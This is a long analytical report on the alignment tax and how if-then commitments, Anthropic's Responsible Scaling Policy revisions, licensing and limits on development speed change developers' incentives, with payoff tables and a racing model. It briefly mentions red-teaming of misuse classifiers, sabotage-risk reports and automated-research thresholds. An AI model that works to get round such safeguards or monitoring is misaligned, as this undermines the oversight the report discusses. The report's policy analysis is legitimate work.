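# If-Then Commitments and Regulation as Ways to Bear a Large Alignment Tax

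## The alignment tax and why one developer may not pay it alone

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with building an aligned AI system, one that reliably tries to do what people want, instead of a comparable unaligned one. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment." Here the term also covers safeguards around a system, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.

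Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other frontier developers train AI models that are among the most capable of the day, and they compete for many of the same customers. A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals, or releases its models later, may fall behind them. The two remedies that have attracted most of the attention are if-then commitments and common rules. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay if they are not ready. A common rule puts the same requirement on all competing developers at once, usually by law.

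### What the tax consists of

In real cases, the size of the tax falls between two extremes, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls "No Tax" and "Max Tax." Under "No Tax," an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. Under "Max Tax," alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness.

The most obvious form of alignment tax is extra money and computing power. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike made a rough guess that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that spending would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A safer model can also need more computing power every time it runs. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the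 unaligned model, it uses twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100%.

An alignment technique can delay a system even if it adds little expense. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates one family of methods, which trains advanced AI systems to have human values, as strong on performance and fairly good on cost but poor on date, because it would probably take longer to get right. Leike writes in his essay that OpenAI took about nine months to turn the raw GPT-3 model into a usable one, and that the same steps later took about three. He warns that this speedup may not last once models outgrow the methods.

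A more recent delay came from safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos only by invitation, to around 40 organizations doing defensive cybersecurity work. The company feared that attackers would use the model against computer systems. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9 after adding new safeguards, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). It is hard to tell how much revenue those two months cost Anthropic. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion, with a 58% jump in March alone, but that jump came before the restriction.

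Safety training can also leave a model worse at its job. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before they answer, defines the tax narrowly as any drop in a model's reasoning score between tests before and after safety training. Papers disagree about how often a drop occurs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with a greater loss of general ability. Later methods reduced the loss but did not quite eliminate it. Two datasets and one model are weak evidence that the loss is inevitable, however, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, concludes that researchers should measure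 safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

The tax can even be negative. Leike noted that people who compared answers to typical prompts preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because GPT-3 had not been trained to help them. That comparison left out refusals, where customers tend to notice safeguards. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious filters that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer filters and found more users, although Leike cautioned that the products differed in other ways. Developers evidently think refusals matter commercially. In September 2026 Anthropic advertised a release with 85% fewer safety interventions on medical or biology questions,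 according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Finally, a developer may turn away a customer altogether. Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By October, a district court had largely sided with Anthropic, a divided appeals panel had then upheld the label, and the company was asking the full appeals court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that other customers might delay or forgo purchases whatever the outcome.

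### Reducing the tax, or getting developers to pay it

Christiano distinguishes between reducing the alignment tax and making developers willing to bear it. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. EA Forum's *alignment tax* divides the second response into persuading individual developers and arranging the coordination that would let a group of them bear the tax together.

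Researchers are still working to reduce the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data, needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues for keeping the tax low because that makes developers more likely to adopt a technique. This report is about how to get developers to bear the tax that remains.

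Competition makes it hard to persuade developers one at a time. Leike argued that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers very easily. He thought companies in such a market could not bear a significant tax unless someone enforced universal standards. Even a developer with no rivals would be somewhat reluctant, because each day it delays, it misses sales to people who would happily have bought the unaligned model.

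Companies in other industries routinely pay for safety. Drug makers also gain by reaching the market early, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that they do not race each other down to low safety standards because regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive for the company responsible. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company also can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. Insurance may not fill that gap. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Nolan reported, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

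When those pressures are weak, Askell and colleagues argue, a race to the bottom can start. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues assume that being first is worth something, but concede that it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they have done better than the pioneers.

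### Two developers and one market

Askell and colleagues describe this race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each participant believes it is in its own interest not to. A small example illustrates this with invented numbers, so only how they relate to each other matters.

Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100. Safety costs a developer 10. If both pay for it, or neither does, they split the market evenly. If only one pays, its product arrives later or does less, and it keeps 30 of the market while its rival takes 70. Each developer that does not pay also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, and this imposes an expected loss of 8 on both. (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the same assumption in a formal model, where a disaster costs every competitor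 something.)

If both pay, each gets 50 − 10 = 40. If neither pays, each gets 50 − 8 − 8 = 34. If only A pays, A gets 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 and B gets 70 − 8 = 62.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A 40, B 40 | A 12, B 62 |
| **A does not pay** | A 62, B 12 | A 34, B 34 |

If B pays, A gets 40 by paying and 62 by not paying. If B doesn't pay, A gets 12 by paying and 34 by not paying. Not paying is better for A by 22 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So neither pays and each gets 34, although both would prefer the 40 they would get if both paid.

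A gains 22 by not paying because it saves 10 and holds 20 more of the market than if it paid, but bears an expected loss of 8 from its own risk. A does not count the other 8 of expected loss, which falls on B. If both pay, neither gains market share from the other, and each spends 10 to avoid losses of 16.

For developers to pay the tax unprompted, research would have to cut the direct cost and the lost market share from a combined 30 to below 8. Customers could also reduce the gain from not paying. If they did not care which developer had paid, that gain would shrink from 22 to 2, and if they even slightly preferred the safer product, paying would be the better choice. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a case where the tax may be small or absent, since few people would buy an unsafe one.

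Askell and colleagues list five things that help companies cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from failing to cooperate, little exposure if the other side does not reciprocate, and little advantage in letting the other side down. In this example, trust alone is not enough, because even if A is certain that B will pay the tax, A does better by 22 if A does not pay. A promise between them would not be enough either, unless there were a penalty for breaking it.

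A penalty can supply that cost. If each developer expects a penalty of more than 22 for not paying the tax, paying it becomes the better choice whatever the other does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if an inspector catches half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 44. That is more than half of the 70 that a lone non-payer takes from the market, so weak inspection requires very large fines.

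### A developer that expects no loss

Suppose instead that a developer expects no loss from the risk, because it thinks the danger is imaginary or that the harm would fall on other people. Its payoff is now 50 if neither developer pays the tax and 40 if both do. It prefers that neither pays, so it has no reason to agree voluntarily, even if it trusts its rival completely and the agreement is perfectly enforceable. It would get 20 if it paid alone and 70 if only its rival paid. It therefore gains 30 by not paying, whether or not its rival pays, and the expected penalty must exceed 30 to make paying worthwhile. If half of breaches are caught, the fine must exceed 60.

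A developer prefers that both pay the tax only if it expects to lose more than 5 from each unsafe developer, because the tax of 10 prevents two such losses. If the expected loss is smaller, the developers have no collective action problem among themselves. The public may still have a serious one, because the table leaves out harm to anyone outside the two companies. Much of the disagreement over voluntary agreements is therefore about how large a loss developers themselves expect.

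### What each remedy changes

An if-then commitment, the approach Holden Karnofsky has proposed, postpones the alignment tax. Until a model shows the tripwire capability, meaning the dangerous ability named in the "if" part, no developer has to spend the 10 or lose market share. This makes the commitment easier to accept, including for a developer that doubts the danger and so expects never to have to spend the 10. But if the capability appears, the payoffs in the table apply again, and a developer that keeps its commitment alone gets 12. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic once committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, and that it now argues some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will slow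 the frontier only if the whole industry does.

A rule that applies to both developers changes their payoffs. With an expected penalty of 25, a developer that does not pay the tax gets 37 instead of 62 if its rival pays, and 9 instead of 34 if its rival does not. Paying the tax yields 40 and 12, so it is better in both cases, and A can pay without losing a fifth of the market to B. The penalty is too small to change the decision of a developer that expects no loss, which would still be 5 better off not paying the tax. It also would not affect a rival outside the regulator's reach, which would face no penalty and keep the full 62.

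## If-then commitments: how they work and how Anthropic's pledge to pause fared

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Most of the paper is about one example, an AI model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky thought the best models of the time probably could not do this, and that it was hard to know whether later ones could.

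### From tripwire to delay

The tripwire in this example is a model's ability to advise a malicious person without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of succeeding, which Karnofsky suggests could mean more than 10%. If a model has this ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are necessary because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

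The most direct test would be to see whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can safely run it. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as chemistry and biology questions that were easier than making a weapon. A model that does badly on these easier tests is unlikely to have the dangerous ability, but one that does well may or may not have it.

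Developers also need a safety margin, because a model can pass the tripwire between two tests. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), issued in September 2023, Anthropic would test whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the danger level. A model that just missed triggering the warning at one test would have only four times as much effective compute at the next, still below the danger level. The margin proved hard to establish. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to provide it. The company dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024.

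A developer can protect a deployed model by training it to refuse harmful requests, using another AI to monitor what users ask, or trying to remove the dangerous knowledge. A red team then tries to get around these measures, and the developer treats them as sufficient only if the team fails. Security for the weights is harder to check, since one weak point can make the other protections useless. Karnofsky also wanted outside auditors to check whether developers kept their commitments. He expected the approach to depend on whether enough qualified auditors emerged and whether regulators eventually backed the commitments with law.

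### Agreement without a shared forecast

People who doubt the danger can support an if-then commitment because it postpones the burden, and people who expect the danger soon can support it because they think it will quickly produce serious safeguards. The two groups don't have to agree on when the danger will arrive, but they still have to agree on which capability is dangerous and what would contain it. The commitment also helps developers plan. A developer that expects the tripwire capability in three years knows roughly when its security team has to be ready.

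Karnofsky outlined a path from voluntary policies to law. For a year or two, more companies would publish commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Standards bodies and auditors would then formalize what had worked, and regulators could start to require it, perhaps as early as 2026. Sixteen companies took a step in this direction at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme," not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. The passages of the pledge that Karnofsky quotes contain no exception based on what rivals do.

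Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organization GovAI counted 12 companies, including Anthropic, with such frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish one. The three frameworks that Karnofsky compared in 2024 differed in how firmly they bound the developer.

| 2024 framework | Does it match safeguards to capability levels? | If the safeguards are not ready |
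|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Pause training or delay deployment |
| OpenAI | Yes | No deployment above "medium" risk, no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind | No, the company decides case by case | Put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols |

Google DeepMind's additional protocols could include more precise early-warning tests, so the company would not have to pause a model's development if it thought those tests were enough.

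### The escape clause

Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. As a capability becomes cheaper to build, more companies can build it, including some that will have made no commitments. He also warned that partial enforcement, even by regulators, could hold back careful developers while careless ones rushed ahead.

His partial remedy was an escape clause that let a developer stop keeping its commitment if someone who was not keeping it came close to building more capable models. Under wording suggested by METR, a developer that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A clause like this could even give a rival a reason to bear the alignment tax. In the two-developer example, if A bears the tax only when B does, B has to choose between 40 if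 both bear it and 34 if neither does. This works only if A can see whether B's safeguards are real and B also fears an accident.

Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's own clause became broader over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to pause as binding.

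### A tripwire that Anthropic could afford

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest skills and resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The company was not certain that its models had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer make a good case that they had not. It built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and it tightened its security.

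In its announcement of version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2026) judged that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company," but it gave no figure. Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth all the effort. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, so Anthropic has not been the only one to bear this burden.

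Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet in the month it took effect. Version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to it. The argument makes sense, but the cost described as "reasonable" was the cost of meeting a standard that Anthropic had just relaxed.

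### Why the pledge to pause went

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that language. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals did, but moved costlier safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

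Part of the explanation is the weakness of simple tests. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it ended up with a precaution it could justify only to itself.

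Political support was also weak. Anthropic complained that governments were now prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and that safety had made little progress at the US federal level. The higher levels of the RSP also seemed to call for safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

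The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, since that finding would require very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky has described feeling enormous pressure of this kind, although he does not think it led the company to unreasonable decisions. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

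### What Anthropic now promises if rivals are careful, or far behind

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on July 8, 2026. It was evidently still in force in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page newer than an August risk report. The policy's terms on competitors concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the remaining threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration.

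If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

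None of these terms requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, which is where a developer loses most by bearing the alignment tax alone. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a term applies. It remains free to pause in other cases and promises to "strongly consider" doing so. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose risks anyway, it must publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision to go ahead.

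Much of the pressure to improve safeguards is now supposed to come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target, by completing an automated system meant to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined.

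### Karnofsky's defence and its critics

Karnofsky led the rewrite and has defended it in the most detail. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success.

He wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards and to try out practices that regulators could later require, and he argues that nobody designed them to bring about a unilateral pause. In his experience, ambitious but achievable goals served those purposes well, while goals that seemed impossible led to vague plans and distorted risk assessments. He grants that Anthropic was responsible for letting people believe it had bound itself. He thinks a pause might be right one day, but he cannot specify the circumstances well enough to promise one. In the politics of early 2026, a pause would have made Anthropic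 look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky also denies that the current race is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a situation like the two-developer example. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. That alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side also gains when only the other pauses. But the race is not a prisoner's dilemma if those rivals would rather have nobody pause than everybody, like the developer that expects no loss from an accident. Then Anthropic could not win them over by offering to pause if they did. In its official explanation, Anthropic is closer to the usual view and describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

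Williams and Freund accept that explanation and conclude that if only a common rule can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for one. Anthropic has since done more, calling in June 2026 for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they doubted that a published report admitting to high risk would cause the same alarm. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports. Still, they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow. That is a persuasive judgment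 of the options Anthropic had in 2026, but it does not excuse the years in which Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

Other critics go further, arguing that a company that can rewrite a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient has not made one. They say that Anthropic employees described the RSP as binding, and that people relied on this when choosing where to work. Karnofsky replies that the revision took about a year of effort, so the company could hardly change the policy at will, and that he has seen few specifics about who promised what. The critics have the stronger argument, because a slow internal process may prevent careless changes but gives outsiders no way to hold a company to its word. Anthropic could also have kept the old pledge and publicly used the escape clause when it had to. Karnofsky thought other developers would only have learned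 from this that they could drop their commitments without alarming anyone.

### A threshold met, and a delay that no rule required

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The evidence was as ambiguous as the earlier results on biology. In August, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this.

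Karnofsky had expected a declaration like this to force a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under the new one, it calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, and risk reports with outside review, but does not by itself require a delay. The episode is equally consistent with his argument that a company will be more candid about a threshold if crossing it has milder consequences, and with the critics' complaint that the threshold no longer stops anything.

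On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a delay of at least six weeks, which the company could extend if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a delay to the training of the company's next-generation model, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The company was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

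Anthropic delayed because its safeguards were not ready, as an if-then commitment would have required, but it chose when to begin the delay and can choose when to end it. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company. We can't tell from one morning's share price how many customers will leave during the delay.

Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that Anthropic can raise standards by example, in a "race to the top." He wrote that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's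 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

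## How standards, licensing and limits on speed change developers' incentives

A 14-day waiting period that Anthropic tries alone delays only Anthropic, but a common rule would delay its rivals too. Two months before Anthropic published its first RSP, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed building such a rule from safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that could include licensing. Anderljung was at GovAI, and his 23 co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The group did not think that the models of 2023 could yet threaten public safety on a large scale, and its proposal was aimed at the next generation.

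### Standards, reporting and enforcement

Under the proposed standards, a developer would test each model during and right after training for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would check the results, which would determine how the developer could release the model. A model that almost certainly posed no severe risk would need no further restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for 12 months. A model that was dangerous only in some uses would need guardrails, such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reliably contain a severe risk, it would keep the model off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

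The standard amounts to an if-then commitment that every developer has to make. It does not by itself reduce what a developer gains by skipping safety, but it defines skipping precisely enough for a regulator to punish it.

Registration and reporting make it harder for developers to skip safety work unnoticed. Developers would disclose information about their models and how they build them, and undergo audits, while the law would protect employees who reported problems. A regulator that catches every breach can deter developers with half the fine it would need if it caught only half of them.

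A supervisory authority could publish the names of developers that break the rules, fine them or bar them from the market. But these penalties come after the breach, when a developer may already have won the customers it wanted. If developers instead needed a licence before deploying a model, as drug companies need approval before selling a drug, an unsafe model would earn nothing, however early it was ready. Developers would then gain nothing by skipping safety, provided the regulator could tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

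Anderljung and his co-authors also considered requiring licences for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without selling it. The US already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for work with certain dangerous pathogens. But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and that it might be too heavy a burden for developers in 2023.

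### From voluntary policies to law

Paul Christiano, who was promoting responsible scaling policies in 2023, argued that they were no substitute for regulation. He doubted that every developer would adopt one or that anyone would oversee them adequately, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would offer voluntarily. He thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a large risk. He supported them partly because he expected them to make regulation easier by showing lawmakers which precautions were practical. He would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

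One reader replied that governments would end up enforcing a framework the companies had invented for themselves, which would make AI development look safe while the companies continued with it. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause supports Christiano's doubts about oversight, but does not settle whether voluntary policies help or hinder regulation.

GovAI has since worked on both. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes frameworks for independent reviews of whether companies follow their own safety policies. On the legal side, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) places the UK between the more cautious EU and the US, which is less willing to address the risks. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie later proposed that the UK enforce the promises that most frontier developers made at the Seoul summit, including mandatory testing before deployment.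 Enforcing these promises would add little cost for developers that already keep them and would remove the advantage of those that do not.

### Objections to licensing

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A company like OpenAI may have its own reasons to do so, since it can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggested that governments subsidize compliance for smaller developers and minimize the burden on them.

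A company may also support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. A company's support for licensing is therefore weak evidence that it hopes to shut out competitors.

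Companies can also capture a regulator later, if it depends on them for expertise. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to hire their own AI experts, consult a wide range of groups, and make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These standard precautions would be hard to maintain in a field where companies employ so many of the experts.

The objection that standards would be fixed too early is stronger. Anthropic's models outgrew its quick biology tests in under three years, so a regulator that based licences on those tests would soon have learned little from them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in better tests first and then update the requirements regularly. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues for starting with broad principles and making them more specific over time. Broad principles stay relevant longer, but breaches of them are harder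 to prove, which lowers the expected penalty.

### What a month of delay is worth

Standards and licences mostly concern how safe a model is, but a government could also limit how fast developers advance. The economist Li Gan models the effects of such a limit in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research, while another 5% goes to safety and the rest to serving customers. Slower capabilities research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before models become very capable.

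Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, $H$, which gives a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-H}$. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means a probability of about 11%. The value of a month, $V$, is the amount by which $H$ falls if all developers take one month longer. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

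while a common rule that maximizes the developers' joint payoff accepts it if $V \ge r$. The symbols, with the values Gan gives them, are:

- $N$, the number of developers: 3.
- $r$, the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later: 0.25%.
- $\kappa$, how much an early finish helps in winning the market: 0.075, so each month's lead improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%.
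- $\pi$, the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize: 0.5.

For a racing developer, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under the common rule, it is 0.25%, about 33 times lower.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose one of three level developers delays by a month. Getting its payoff later lowers its expected value by 0.25%. Its chance of the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers that value by another 2.5% because the prize is worth 1.5 times its expected payoff. But its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, so $V$ has to be three times its total loss of 2.75%. If all three delay together, nobody falls behind and the full amount of hazard is removed, so only the 0.25% loss from the later payoff remains.

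| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and set $\kappa$ so that this was their best choice. The model therefore cannot show how hard developers race. If the risk of racing is 25% instead, the threshold for a racing developer falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. If the risk of racing is below about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers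 give median risks of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than these general estimates imply.

The 69-month rule is also close to a ban, since it leaves capability research with less than a thousandth of all computing power for almost six years. It reflects only the developers' joint interest and leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what customers would lose by waiting. The version capped at one year is easier to imagine as policy and still lowers risk by 28 percentage points.

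In this model, a licensing system that kept out a third developer would lower the risk from 75% to 53%. This result does not address critics' fear that licensing would protect incumbents, because the model has no prices and so leaves out what customers lose when competition weakens.

### One developer's restraint and a safety quota

Gan also holds one developer to a low research share and lets its two rivals choose their best responses.

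| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk under a common rule at the same share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

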